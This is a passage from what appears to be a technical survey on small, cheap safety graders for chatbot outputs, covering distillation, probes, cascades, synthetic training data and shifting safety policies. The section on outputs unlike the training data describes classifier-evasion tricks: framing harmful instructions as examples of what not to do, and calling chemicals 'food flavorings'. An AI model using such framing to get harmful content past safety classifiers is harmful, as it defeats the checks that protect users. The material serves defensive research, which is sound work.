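The same calculation works with the weighted concepts of the running example. Suppose an unsafe output contains a ready-made phone script for tricking a colleague, and the small grader marks "concerns deceiving or harming somebody" but misses "contains a message the user could send as it stands". The output then scores 0.35, and the loss is −log 0.35, or about 1.05. Correcting the missed mark raises the score to 0.67 and lowers the loss to 0.40. The other marks were already right, so the developer knows to retrain the predictor for the missed concept.

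Yu and Zhao average this drop over all labelled texts, retrain the predictors with the largest drops, and have the teacher write extra short texts for those concepts. On MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, the full method reached 68.4% accuracy, compared with 65.7% for a version with unlinked concepts and 63.2% for a network that predicted the label without concepts. On Yelp reviews the three scores were much closer, at 95.6%, 94.7% and 94.0%. Removing the targeted retraining lowered accuracy more than removing any other component on all eight benchmarks.

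None of those benchmarks concerns safety grading. The method also treats the teacher's concept labels as correct, so if the teacher mislabels a concept the same way every time, there is no error to trace.

### Three hundred training samples

A model that already understands language can learn a narrow distinction from far less data. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) found in *HarmMetric Eval* that large models used as graders overrate the harm of empty agreement, such as "Sure, here is a step-by-step guide" with nothing after it. GPT-4o gave such replies an average harm score of 0.96 out of 1, even with a grading prompt that explicitly told it to treat them as safe. This is the same mistake as flagging the bare offer of help under version 1 of the running example's policy.

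ROUGE-1 recall, a much older tool, did better. It measures how many of the words in a reference answer also appear in the response. An empty agreement shares few words with a real harmful answer, so it scores low. To label training data, Yang and colleagues ranked a set of responses by their ROUGE score, kept the top 100 and the bottom 100, and turned the scores into soft labels near 1 and 0. They then added 100 responses with human labels, half of them harmful. Only 100 of the 300 samples used to train their HarmClassifier therefore had human labels.

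They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on these samples with the soft-label loss, using the model's probability of answering "Yes" as $q$. On their own benchmark, the fine-tuned model scored 0.967 out of 1 at ranking harmful responses above empty agreement, compared with 0.679 for GPT-4o with almost the same prompt. Because the two graders use different base models, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the 300 samples.

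HarmClassifier also agreed with people on 82.9% of the human-labelled items in HarmBench, a benchmark outside its training data, while HarmBench's own classifier agreed on 82.5%. The set has fewer than 650 items, so the gap is three items at most. Matching a purpose-built classifier after so little training is a good result, but a model with 7 billion parameters needs a fair amount of compute for a small grader.

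### Training data written from the policy

Public data or stored traffic may contain few examples of what a policy forbids, and even fewer harmless texts on the same topics. A large model can write both kinds of text from the policy. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from Astroware AI, describes an open classifier for user prompts built this way. Its safety policy has 46 parts and 2,940 subcategories, and the company generated about 1.26 million training and test records from it.

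Of these records, 35% are harmful, 48% are "harmless-boundary" records, which stay close to a harmful topic but have a legitimate purpose, and 17% are everyday requests. The generator writes each harmful prompt together with a harmless partner that shares its subject and much of its vocabulary, so a model can't tell the two apart by the shared words. For arson, both prompts might mention accelerants and pour patterns, but one asks how to start a fire and the other asks how investigators recognize arson.

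The generator also applies each kind of disguise, such as role-play or computer code, to both harmful and harmless prompts. If only harmful prompts were disguised, the classifier would learn to treat the disguise itself as a sign of harm. Each prompt goes into the same part of the data as its partner, its translations and its other variants. Otherwise the classifier could be trained on a harmful prompt and tested on its partner, and it might answer correctly because it had already seen the topic.

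In the running example, the developer could use the written policy to generate pairs of texts, each with a phishing message and a training handout that quotes a similar message and points out its warning signs. People would need to review these pairs, because a handout might quote enough of the message to be usable, and version 1 would then forbid both texts.

The smaller HaloGuard model, with 0.8 billion parameters, averaged an F1 of 90.9 over seven benchmarks. The best of the other open classifiers compared, PolyGuard-Qwen with 7 billion parameters, averaged 87.0. HaloGuard's largest leads were on ToxicChat and WildGuardTest. The generator had borrowed phrasing from the training portions of both datasets, so HaloGuard had trained on text in a similar style. HaloGuard led by less on OpenAI's moderation benchmark, which is not a listed source of phrasing. Because the comparison is between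 finished systems, it does not show how much of the gain came from the matched pairs.

*HaloGuard 1.0* reports inconsistent results for its larger model, which has 4 billion parameters. The abstract reports an over-flagging rate of 3.5% and attributes better precision to the extra size. In the results section, the rate is 4.7%, slightly worse than the small model's 4.3%, and the main improvement is in recall.

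### Three cheap forms of grader

The Qwen student in the CPU recipe is a small language model that writes its verdict as text. Such a model can in principle also read a written policy with each output it grades, as a later section discusses. DistilBERT is a text encoder that processes the whole text in one pass and returns one score per category, and it cannot take new instructions.

A linear probe is smaller still. While a language model reads or writes text, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or part of a word). A probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights and adds them up:

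$$q_t = \sigma\big(W^\top \psi_t + b\big)$$

Here $\psi_t$ holds the activations at token $t$, $W$ and $b$ are the learned weights and constant, and $\sigma$ is the S-shaped function that turns a sum into a score in logistic regression.

A rough rule puts the cost of running a language model at two operations per parameter for each token. The table applies it to the three forms, with a probe on one layer of 4,096 activations, the width of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model:

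| Form | Example | Operations per token | What it reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small language model | Qwen2.5-0.5B | about 1 billion | text |
| Text encoder | DistilBERT | about 130 million | text |
| Linear probe | one layer, 4,096 activations | about 8,000 | a larger model's activations |

The probe takes this little compute only if the chatbot is running anyway. A developer who grades replies as the chatbot writes them already has the activations. To grade 50,000 outputs stored as plain text, the developer would have to run the chatbot over all of them again, which takes about 16 billion operations per token for an 8-billion-parameter model. The probe also needs retraining for each new version of the chatbot, because the activations are different.

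Training a probe is complicated because each label applies to a whole conversation, while the probe scores every token. The first sentence of a harmful reply may be harmless, and a single odd token can set off a false alarm. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) build safeguards for Anthropic's Claude models. They average the probe's raw values over a sliding window before turning them into a score. With a window of 16 tokens, for example, one value of 8 among fifteen values of −4 averages −3.25, which gives a score of 0.04. Without averaging, that one token would score above 0.99. They also weight the loss toward the tokens that matter most for the verdict.

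The probes were about as robust as small fine-tuned classifiers on a stored set of attacks. Combining a probe with a separate classifier worked better than either alone, probably because the two pick up different signals.

### Sending doubtful outputs to a large model

A cheap grader does not have to decide every case. If it costs $c_1$ per output, the large model costs $c_2$, and a share $e$ of outputs goes on to the large model, then the average cost per output is

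$$C = c_1 + e\,c_2$$

Suppose the developer in the running example accepts the small grader's verdict when its score is below 0.2 or above 0.8 and sends the rest to the large model (the counts are invented):

| Small grader's score | Outputs | Truly unsafe | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 41,500 | 500 | small grader: safe |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 5,000 | 1,500 | large model |
| Above 0.8 | 3,500 | 2,600 | small grader: unsafe |

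The large model now reads a tenth of the outputs. With the reasoning version of GPT-4o at the 2024 figures, this costs about $34 and takes just under four hours, instead of $340 and 38 hours. These are the hard cases, so suppose its recall on them is only 80% and its over-flagging rate is 10%. It then catches 1,200 of the 1,500 violations and wrongly flags 350 of the 3,500 safe outputs. Compared with the small grader alone at a threshold of 0.5, overall recall rises from 81% to 83% (3,800 of 4,600), and the over-flagging rate drops from 5.0% to 2.8%.

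Most of the benefit is fewer false flags. The 500 violations that the small grader scores below 0.2 never reach the large model. Even if the developer sent the large model everything scored above 0.2, for about 58 dollars, recall could not exceed 89% (4,100 of 4,600 violations).

Cunningham and colleagues use this second arrangement. Their first classifier either clears an exchange or sends it to the second stage, and its threshold is low enough to catch the vast majority of known attacks. In an early version, the first stage used about a third as much compute per exchange as the second and sent on about 10% of traffic. With $c_2$ set to 1, the formula gives 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43, so the system uses less than half the compute needed to run the second stage on everything. The first stage accounts for 77% of the system's compute.

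With those proportions, reducing the first stage's compute would save much more than making it more selective. If the first stage used no compute, the total would fall from 0.43 to 0.10. The final system therefore uses a probe as its first stage, and a probe combined with a separate classifier as its second. It uses about an eighth as much compute as the early version. Eliminating the first stage's compute would not save that much, so the second stage must also use less compute or handle less traffic. On real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of exchanges.

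### Outputs unlike the training data

A narrow grader can do well on text like its training data and fail on a type of response missing from that data. Yang and colleagues tested this by pairing each harmful request with four harmful responses and several kinds of harmless ones. A grader gets full credit for a request only if it scores all four harmful responses above the harmless one. For off-topic answers and empty agreement, a tie earns half credit.

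| Grader | Against refusals | Against off-topic answers | Against empty agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| WildGuard | 0.58 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| HarmClassifier | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

ShieldGemma, an open classifier from Google, separated harmful responses from refusals perfectly but often scored empty agreement at least as high as real instructions. This is partly because the criteria differ. Yang and colleagues count a response as harmful only if it is useful to the person asking, so a classifier trained to treat agreement as a violation would score badly here even if it applied its training criteria correctly. HarmClassifier also has an advantage because its makers designed it after seeing where the others failed.

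Differences in criteria don't explain the opposite error, scoring harmful text as safe. Some attacks present harmful instructions as examples of what not to do, supposedly for education. LlamaGuard, an early model in the same family as the CPU recipe's teacher, gave such responses an average score of 0.08, almost the same as clearly safe text.

Attackers look for such gaps. Cunningham and colleagues describe people who got a model to call chemicals "food flavorings", which made the reply look harmless to a classifier that read only the output. A classifier that reads the request and the reply together is more likely to recognize the substitution. In tests with paid attackers, the older system, with separate classifiers for input and output, had 13 serious failures in 695,000 queries. A classifier that read both together had 2 in 226,000. That is about half the rate, but the counts are small.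 The older system's rate would produce about four failures in 226,000 queries on average, and two or fewer would occur by chance about a fifth of the time.

A prompt's language can cause a classifier to miss harmful prompts or flag harmless ones. In early tests for *HaloGuard 1.0*, a classifier trained on English missed far more harmful prompts once they were translated. The company then added translations to the training data, but only of the harmful prompts. The next version treated non-Latin script as a sign of harm, and it flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with almost complete confidence. The company trained the released models on both harmless and harmful prompts in all 46 languages.

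## What it means for safety criteria to change

A developer trains a small grader on outputs and labels collected at one time. Later, the policy, the mix of outputs, the labelers or the teacher model may change. Each change has different consequences for the existing labels.

### Four kinds of change

Let $x$ be an output together with the request it answers, and let $y$ be the right verdict on it under the current policy. $P(x)$ describes the traffic as the share of each kind of output. $P(y \mid x)$ describes the policy as the probability that "unsafe" is the right verdict for a given output. This probability is 0 or 1 under a clear rule. If the rule is ambiguous, we can treat it as the share of policy owners who would call the output unsafe.

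A policy change alters the right verdict for at least some outputs. A traffic shift alters how often outputs occur. With subscripts 1 and 2 for before and after:

$$\text{policy change: } P_2(y \mid x) \neq P_1(y \mid x) \qquad\qquad \text{traffic shift: } P_2(x) \neq P_1(x)$$

In machine learning, a change in the correct labels for given inputs is usually called real drift, and a change in the distribution of inputs is called virtual drift, according to the survey *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023). *Understanding Continual Learning Settings with Data Distribution Drift Analysis* (2021) defines real drift more narrowly, requiring that the input distribution stay the same. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) calls a change in both at once mixture drift.

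The developer has only proxy labels for $y$. Let $h$ be the label people give and $t$ the label the teacher model gives. In a reading change, people start to label the same outputs differently although the owners have changed nothing, so $P(h \mid x)$ changes but $P(y \mid x)$ does not. In a teacher change, a different model or prompt replaces the one used for labelling, and $P(t \mid x)$ changes.

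| Case | What changes | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| The owners adopt version 2 of the policy, while the chatbot and its users stay the same | $P(y \mid x)$ | policy change |
| A chain of schools starts using the chatbot, and homework questions triple | $P(x)$ | traffic shift |
| After a month of work, annotators pass vague tips that they used to flag | $P(h \mid x)$ | reading change |
| The provider updates the teacher model, and the new version no longer flags a friendly tone | $P(t \mid x)$ | teacher change |
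| The owners adopt version 2 on the day the developer releases a chattier chatbot | $P(y \mid x)$ and $P(x)$ | policy change and traffic shift |

Policy changes, reading changes and teacher changes look the same in a table of labels, because in each case an output's label changes. But they call for different responses, because a policy change makes the old labels out of date, while after a reading change the old labels may be right and the new ones wrong.

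The text of a policy can change without changing the policy itself. *Multilingual Content Moderation* (2023) collected the rules of Reddit communities every week or two and found that many edits only added a full stop or capitalized a word. In a few cases, moderators had added rules that would change their decisions.

Teacher changes are easy to overlook because a provider can update a model without telling its customers. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) tested a switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash and found that the newer model graded a little more leniently on both datasets. Li detects such changes by having the current model regrade a fixed set of items with fixed human labels, so that only a change in the model can change its scores.

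When two kinds of change coincide, a single violation rate can be misleading. Suppose 9.2% of the old chatbot's outputs contain harmful detail and 2% are bare offers of help. For the new chatbot, the figures are 8% and 4% (all invented). The violation rates are then:

| | Old chatbot | New chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 of the policy | 9.2% | 8.0% |
| Version 2 of the policy | 11.2% | 12.0% |

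The developer's reports would show a rise from 9.2% to 12.0%. Most of this rise comes from the change in policy. The new chatbot is safer than the old one under version 1 and slightly less safe under version 2, so even the direction of the traffic effect depends on the policy. To compare the two chatbots, the developer has to grade both sets of outputs under the same version.

### People who change their criteria while they grade

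The best-known evidence that criteria change during labelling comes from a small study of software practitioners. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) introduces EvalGen, a tool that helps people write automatic checks for a model's outputs. GPT-4 suggests criteria, the user edits them, and GPT-4 then writes several candidate checks for each one. Meanwhile, the user marks outputs as good or bad, and the tool keeps the checks that best match those marks.

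Nine practitioners who had built products on language models tried the tool for up to 40 minutes each, thinking aloud. In their standard task, GPT-3.5-Turbo had to pick out up to three well-known entities from each of 100 tweets and describe each entity in a sentence, without extracting hashtags.

Shankar and colleagues found that participants needed criteria to grade outputs, but that grading changed the criteria. They named this criteria drift. Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new types of bad output, and the same five also reinterpreted existing criteria. Two of them had required every extracted entity to be a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs they wanted to require it only of most entities. Another began to wonder whether "Nike" was acceptable when the tweet said "#Nike". One participant twice marked an output as bad just to stay consistent with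 earlier marks, without believing it was bad.

Shankar and colleagues doubt that the criteria would have settled with more time, because participants were adapting them to the outputs they saw. But the sessions were short, and few participants went through the process more than once. Participants also had no established policy to apply and were deciding what they wanted, so a change of mind was a legitimate change to the criteria.

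In safety grading, whether a new judgement changes the criterion or is a labelling error depends on who makes it. A policy owner who grades 50 replies and realizes that bare offers of help ought to count has begun version 2, but if a hired annotator reaches the same conclusion and starts flagging such replies under version 1, the labels are wrong. In the proper-noun example, participants relaxed a criterion after seeing how often the model failed it, which also suggests a risk for safety work.

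### Do standards move, or do people react to what they see?

A later study, *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026), recruited five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten lay people who had used such services. Each participant read three requests in one field, such as one for weight-loss advice, and wrote criteria for a good response before seeing any outputs. They then read three model responses to each request and revised or added criteria. Five language models did the same task.

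Each group wrote roughly the same number of criteria before and after seeing the responses, but the subjects changed. The dietitians wrote no criteria about whether a response was easy to understand before they saw the responses, and an average of 4.2 afterwards. The groups' criteria also became more alike, because they all wrote about features of the responses they had just read. For example, one dietitian asked for a bulleted list of foods after reading responses with different layouts.

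Szymanski and colleagues ask how much of this change is genuine criteria drift and how much is a reaction to particular responses, which they compare to overfitting. Their design can't answer the question, because everyone in a field read the same responses. If two groups had read different responses and then written different criteria, that would have been evidence that they were reacting to the responses.

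A third explanation, which seems likely in some cases, is that the standard stayed the same and the person only stated more of it. Before seeing any responses, dietitians had listed diets that a response should avoid. One of them added the paleo diet to the exclusions only after a response recommended it, but she had probably disapproved of it all along.

Szymanski and colleagues recommend that experts write their criteria before they see any outputs, and return afterwards to look for errors and omissions if time allows. This prevents the system under test from influencing a safety policy, but the first draft will miss violations that nobody has imagined yet.

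Ordinary inconsistency can also look like a changing standard. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. Each researcher rated one idea in both rounds without being told it would return. The average rating of the repeated idea rose by 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 10, but the 95% interval ran from −0.12 to 1.01, so there may have been no general shift. The weights researchers gave to qualities such as originality and clarity did not change significantly either.

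Individual ratings varied a lot more. The intraclass correlation between the two rounds was 0.59, where 1 would mean that everyone repeated their rating exactly. A single researcher's rating would have had to change by about 4.4 points to be distinguishable from noise. The title's claim that judgment "drifts" is therefore stronger than the evidence supports, since the results fit equally well with people applying stable standards inconsistently.

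Zhang, Wang and Chen also tuned a model to the first round of ratings and used it to choose new ideas. These scored 0.29 points higher than the earlier ones, but when they subtracted each person's change on the repeated idea, the gain became −0.16. They conclude that the tuning brought no lasting improvement. However, the interval for the corrected figure runs from −0.77 to 0.45, so it doesn't rule out that the whole gain was real. Repeating items is still a useful precaution. If a developer includes some old outputs in each new batch, a change in how the criteria are read will show up as a consistent change in the labels on those outputs.

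A traffic shift can cause a reading change. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* explains that people looking for something rare usually become more reluctant to report it, though some experiments have found the opposite. In *Hip fracture or not?*, experts reported fractures more readily when fractures were common, and novices reported them more readily when they were rare. The difference between the groups was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04). If safety labellers behave similarly, they could draw the line in a different place when half of a batch is unsafe than when the batch is a random sample of traffic.

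### Pinterest's golden set

*Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure that distinguishes several of these changes. Trained specialists label a "golden set" of items, then discuss them until they settle the verdict. Pinterest grades its other labellers, both people and models, against these labels.

The company keeps a permanent record of every version of the policy and ties each label to one version, so anyone who finds an old label can tell which rules the specialist was applying. It also publishes each edition of the golden set as a fixed dataset.

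Specialists' time is expensive, so the company reserves it for items unlike those already in the golden set. Candidates come from user reports and samples of the platform's content. A model converts each image into an embedding, which a classifier uses to estimate the probability that a similar item is already in the set. Items with a low probability get priority. If the selection weight is one over the probability, an item at 0.02 is 25 times as likely to be chosen as one at 0.5. The specialists label the chosen items, and the company publishes a new edition.

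Tian and colleagues check each edition for coverage and divergence. Coverage is the share of 256 broad groups of images that appear at least once in the set. Divergence measures how much the mix of images in the set differs from the mix on the platform, from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different). They accept high divergence because they deliberately collect rare content and edge cases.

When the owners change the policy, the specialists relabel the golden set under the new guidelines. A flow diagram shows how many items moved from each old label to each new one, and the policy team can look at the diagram before changing any grader. Afterwards, the company tests all its labellers against the new labels only.

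The company checks for the other kinds of change separately. It tests its model on the newest items in the golden set to see whether new content is causing errors. To detect faults in the system, such as an unintended software change, it runs the same model with the same prompt on an old edition of the set. Any large change in those results must come from the system itself.

These checks matter because Pinterest now uses a language model instead of a majority vote of three people to estimate how common violations are. The switch cut the cost by a factor of more than 30. In the paper's results for adult content, every model's Youden's J was 3 to 35 percentage points lower than that of a single non-expert, so the paper's description of the models as on par with a single non-expert is generous.

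The embeddings and groups describe what an image looks like, so high coverage doesn't guarantee that the golden set contains the cases a new rule will affect. In the running example, bare offers of help resemble ordinary friendly replies. A sampler that selects unfamiliar items could miss them, and if the set had none, relabelling it would show no flips. Tian and colleagues give neither the size of their golden set nor the number of flips, so their paper doesn't show how much a real policy update changes the labels.

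### Which verdicts flip

The developer in the running example can follow the same procedure with the 300 outputs in the reference set. People labelled them under version 1 some months ago, and now label them again under version 2 (the counts are invented):

| | Version 2: unsafe | Version 2: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1: unsafe | 28 | 2 | 30 |
| Version 1: safe | 9 | 261 | 270 |
| Total | 37 | 263 | 300 |

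Eleven verdicts flipped, but the new policy doesn't explain all of them. Version 2 adds a prohibition and removes none, so it can't make any output safe that was unsafe before. The two flips from unsafe to safe must come from a labelling error or a change in how the policy is read. When the owners examine the other nine, they find six bare offers of help and three borderline cases of harmful detail. Both versions treat harmful detail the same way, so the new policy doesn't explain those three flips either.

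The policy change therefore accounts for 6 of the 300 outputs, or 2%, and the other five flips are noise or a change in how people read the policy. That much noise is normal, since two rounds will disagree on about six of 300 outputs if people get 1% of labels wrong at random each time. To separate the causes without examining each flip, the developer could have the same people relabel part of the set under both versions. Any disagreement between the original and repeated version 1 labels can't come from the policy change.

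Suppose the owners restore the original verdict on the five other outputs, which leaves 36 unsafe outputs under version 2. If the small grader catches 24 of the 30 older violations and none of the bare offers, its recall drops from 80% to 67%.

The developer should also report results on the flipped outputs separately, because a grader's overall score on the new labels can rise even when it has become worse at the rules that still apply. This contradicts Tian and colleagues' argument that a test against the new labels alone is enough to reveal the decline because the overall score will drop. Suppose a retrained grader catches five of the six bare offers but only 21 of the 30 older violations. Its overall recall rises from 67% to 72%, while its recall on harmful detail falls from 80% to 70%.

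*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) gives a reason for caution about letting the teacher model do the relabelling. The researchers reversed the meaning of the grading criterion for 1,000 health conversations and left everything else unchanged. A judge that followed the criterion would always have reversed its verdict, but the judge they tested did so for only 16.8% of the responses written by Gemma and 32.2% of those written by Llama. A 7-billion-parameter model wrote the reversed criteria and the researchers checked them by hand, but poor wording may still explain some of the failures. Even so, a model that largely ignores a reversed criterion could easily miss a new clause, and the flip table would then make the policy change look smaller than it is.

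### What monitoring can detect without labels

Labels are expensive, so developers would like to detect changes from the outputs alone. This can work for a traffic shift. When the chain of schools joins, the share of homework questions rises, and a program can detect the rise by comparing this month's outputs with last month's. Such a shift may be harmless, or it may bring in more outputs of a kind the grader handles badly.

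A policy change on unchanged traffic is invisible to any such program. Suppose a monitor reads a batch of outputs, along with the small grader's scores for them, and decides whether to raise an alarm. The scores depend only on the outputs, so the alarm does too. Then

$$\big|P_2(\text{alarm}) - P_1(\text{alarm})\big| \le \delta$$

where $\delta$ is the total variation distance between batches before and after the change, meaning the largest difference in probability that any event can have between them. If the traffic is the same, $\delta$ is zero, and the alarm is exactly as likely before the policy change as after it. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026) proves a closely related result for models that rank shares on the stock market: if only the relation between inputs and outcomes changes, no summary of the model's scores can detect it better than chance.

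In the running example, the small grader flags 12% of the old chatbot's outputs both before and after the owners adopt version 2. It still scores the offer to help with the password trick at 0.35. Correcting the flag rate with the recall and specificity measured under version 1 still gives about 9.3%, although the true rate has risen to 11.2%.

If the traffic shifts at the same time, an alarm may go off, but only because of the traffic. A developer who sees that the new chatbot is chattier might accept that as the full explanation and never check whether the criteria changed too. Reading changes don't show in the outputs either. Nor do teacher changes, until someone has the new teacher relabel items whose old labels were kept.

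The owners of a policy know when they rewrite it, so they can announce, date and version the change. They may not notice when their interpretation of the policy changes, and then only new labels can reveal it. If the change affects 2% of outputs, labeling 50 random outputs gives a 64% chance of including at least one affected output, and labeling 150 gives a 95% chance. Recognizing the change takes more labels, because one changed verdict could equally be an error.

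## Small graders that read the written policy each time

A classifier such as DistilBERT has version 1 of the policy built into its weights. When the owners adopt version 2, the developer has to collect new labels and retrain it. A language model can instead read the policy text $s$ along with each output $x$ and base its verdict on both, so the developer can replace $s$ at any time.

In the running example, the owners add a sentence that forbids agreeing to help with a harmful request. The developer pastes in the new text, reruns the grader on the 50,000 stored outputs and has verdicts under version 2 the same day, without new training labels. OpenAI recommends this kind of grader for harms that change quickly and for developers with too few examples to train a classifier. The method works only if the verdicts match the new text.

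### How training can leave the policy unread

Suppose the developer fine-tunes a small language model on 5,000 outputs that the teacher model labelled under version 1 of the policy, and puts the full text of version 1 before each output. Because that text is always the same, it gives no information about the label, and a model that ignores it can reach the same loss as one that uses it. Replacing the text with version 2 later may therefore not change the model's verdicts. *SingGuard* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a shortcut between surface patterns and fixed labels, and warns that a new policy in the prompt does not guarantee new verdicts.

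Adding labels under version 2 helps less than one might expect, because the two versions disagree on only about 2% of outputs. If every output has a label under each version, a grader that ignores the policy can still match 99% of the labels, since it errs only on that 2% of outputs and only under one version.

The training loss shows the same problem. An output that is unsafe under one version of the policy and safe under the other appears with both labels, so the best score a grader can give it without reading the policy is 0.5, for a loss of log 2, or 0.69. Only 2% of outputs are like this, so they add just 0.02 × 0.69 = 0.014 to the average loss, and reading the policy can lower the loss very little. If every output had opposite labels under two policies, a grader that ignored the policy would do no better than chance, with an average loss of 0.69.

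### Contradictory examples in CoPE

Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025), in *CoPE*, built their training data on this idea. CoPE is a content classifier with 9 billion parameters that reads a policy and a text and returns a single token, 0 or 1. They made it from Google's Gemma 2 9B with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed.

Each training example consists of a policy, a text and a label, and the same text appears with different labels under different policies. For example, a subtle slight would violate a hate-speech policy that forbids subtle slights against many groups, but not one that forbids only violent threats against a few. The policies don't have to be sensible to be useful for training, as long as each gives a clear answer.

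A vague rule such as "prohibit offensive content about protected groups" would let the model guess from general ideas about offensiveness. The researchers therefore looked for vague passages with a procedure they call binocular labelling:

1. They wrote a policy, and Claude 3 Opus rewrote it in different words with the same meaning.
2. SafetyKit, a labelling tool based on GPT-4, labelled the same texts under each wording.
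3. People reviewed only the texts on which the two sets of labels differed, corrected the labels and clarified the policy.
4. They repeated this until the two sets agreed with an F1 above 0.9.

This saves a lot of human labelling, but if GPT-4 misreads a rule in the same way under both wordings, the labels match and nobody reviews them. Chakrabarti and colleagues describe the 0.9 threshold as agreement among people, although their procedure compares GPT-4's labels under two wordings.

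The researchers started with a moderately strict policy in each of seven areas, including hate speech, self-harm and drug sales. They wrote four variations of each policy, from very permissive to very strict, and worded each differently. With only these, a model could still label a text by comparing its estimated severity with how strict the policy sounds, without checking what the policy lists. The next set of variations makes this harder. For some of the areas, the researchers made three to five copies of each policy and deleted a category or definition from each copy, such as one protected group, without changing the other words. The label on a text attacking that group then changes, although the policy looks almost the same.

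For the test, they held back a random set of texts and a random set of policy variations. The table gives F1 scores, including two classifiers with fixed categories where those categories covered the area:

| Test set | CoPE | GPT-4o | ShieldGemma 9B | Llama Guard 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, own data | 91 | 87 | 80 | 74 |
| Hate speech, public Ethos data | 84 | 84 | 82 | 83 |
| Toxicity | 90 | 75 | – | – |
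| Sexual content | 89 | 82 | 85 | 60 |
| Self-harm | 88 | 88 | 78 | 73 |
| Harassment | 73 | 30 | 52 | – |

CoPE matched or beat GPT-4o in every row of the results tables, a good result for a model that its makers put at about 1% of the size of frontier models. However, the tables leave out violent threats and drug sales, and CoPE had an advantage in most rows because the reference labels came from the same procedure as its training labels. On the public Ethos data, it only tied with GPT-4o, and the two classifiers with fixed categories came within two points. A grader that reads the policy has little advantage when the policy is close to what ordinary classifiers already apply.

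The held-back policies were also variations on the same seven starting policies. The test therefore shows that CoPE can handle a new mixture of familiar rules, but gives little evidence about how it would handle a new type of rule, such as version 2's ban on offers of help. The F1 scores don't show how often CoPE changed its verdict on a given text when the policy changed.

Chakrabarti and colleagues report CoPE's speed and hardware but not a price. CoPE takes less than 200 milliseconds per text on an Nvidia A100, so it could grade the 50,000 outputs one after another in under three hours. They say it can run on a single consumer graphics card, but their example, the L40S, is a data-centre card. By the rule of two operations per parameter, CoPE needs about 18 billion operations per token, 18 times as many as the half-billion-parameter Qwen student in the CPU recipe. It also has to read the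 policy, which makes up more than three quarters of its input if the policy is 1,000 tokens and each output is 300. A developer can put the policy first and reuse that part of the computation for every output.

CoPE's training covered only English and excluded rules that depend on whether a claim is true or what an author intends. Version 2 may partly fall outside this training, because whether a request is harmful can depend on the user's intentions.

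### Business rules, edited rules and reasoning

A developer may also want to enforce rules unrelated to the usual categories of harm. Air Canada, for example, had to honour refunds that its chatbot had offered by mistake. In *DynaGuard*, Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025) trained graders for such cases. They wrote about 500 rules by hand, used language models to expand them to 5,000, and combined these into 40,000 policies, most with only a few rules. Language models then wrote conversations to go with the policies.

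GPT-4o labelled each conversation one rule at a time, and a conversation counted as violating the policy if it broke any rule. Hoover and colleagues did this because general models judge best when given a single rule. The small grader then learned the harder task of checking the whole policy at once. Three annotators checked 743 of the more difficult examples, and their agreement with the automatic labels had a kappa of 0.85.

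Each conversation was written for its own policy, so unlike CoPE's data, this data does not depend on giving the same text opposite labels. The model still needs the policy to judge a conversation about refunds, for example, because the conversation doesn't show whether the company allows them. But half of the 80,000 examples in the first training stage came from existing safety datasets, which the researchers converted into simple policies such as "Do not print harmful content". A model can label many of these examples correctly without reading the policy.

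The test set is harder than CoPE's in one respect, because none of its rules appeared in training. On its 543 examples, the 8-billion-parameter DynaGuard outperformed GPT-4o-mini. Llama Guard 3, which received the rules as a custom category, had an F1 of only 13.1%. DynaGuard can write out its reasoning or give a verdict directly, and its F1 is only 1.3 points lower with direct verdicts. Long policies are harder to apply. Qwen3, a general model tested for comparison, became less accurate as policies grew from one rule to more than 40.

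SingGuard, from Ant Group, grades images as well as text, and its training is closer to CoPE's. Bai and colleagues took labelled examples, edited the rules by widening or narrowing their scope, adding exemptions, or changing what counts as evidence, and then recomputed the label for each edited policy. They also showed the model the same rules in full, summarised, merged, retitled, or with some left out. This trains the model to give the same verdict when the wording, order or titles change but the meaning doesn't.

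OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard comes in versions with 20 and 120 billion parameters, so it is small only compared with the largest models. It writes out its reasoning about how the policy applies before giving a verdict. OpenAI developed the method on an internal model, which it rewarded during training for matching human experts' verdicts.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test in which the model receives several policies at once and must judge the text correctly under all of them. The larger version did so on 46.3% of texts and the smaller on 43.6%, compared with about 32% for the general models they were made from and 43.2% for the much larger gpt-5-thinking. These figures look low because a text counts as wrong if any one verdict is wrong. If there were ten policies with independent errors, 93% accuracy on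 each would give about 48% on all ten.

OpenAI also acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled samples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and suggests that a dedicated classifier may be worth the effort for more complex risks. The developer in the running example could not easily build one, because the budget covers only 400 human labels and the tens of thousands more that the teacher model can supply would include its mistakes. Better labels may be worth paying for if the criterion stays the same for years, but if its owners revise it every few months, the classifier could be out of date before it has repaid its cost.

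### Changing decided cases instead of the text

A grader can also take its policy from past decisions instead of written rules. *CaseLaw* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, built at the social media company Xiaohongshu, that compares each new post with a library of posts that moderators have already ruled on.

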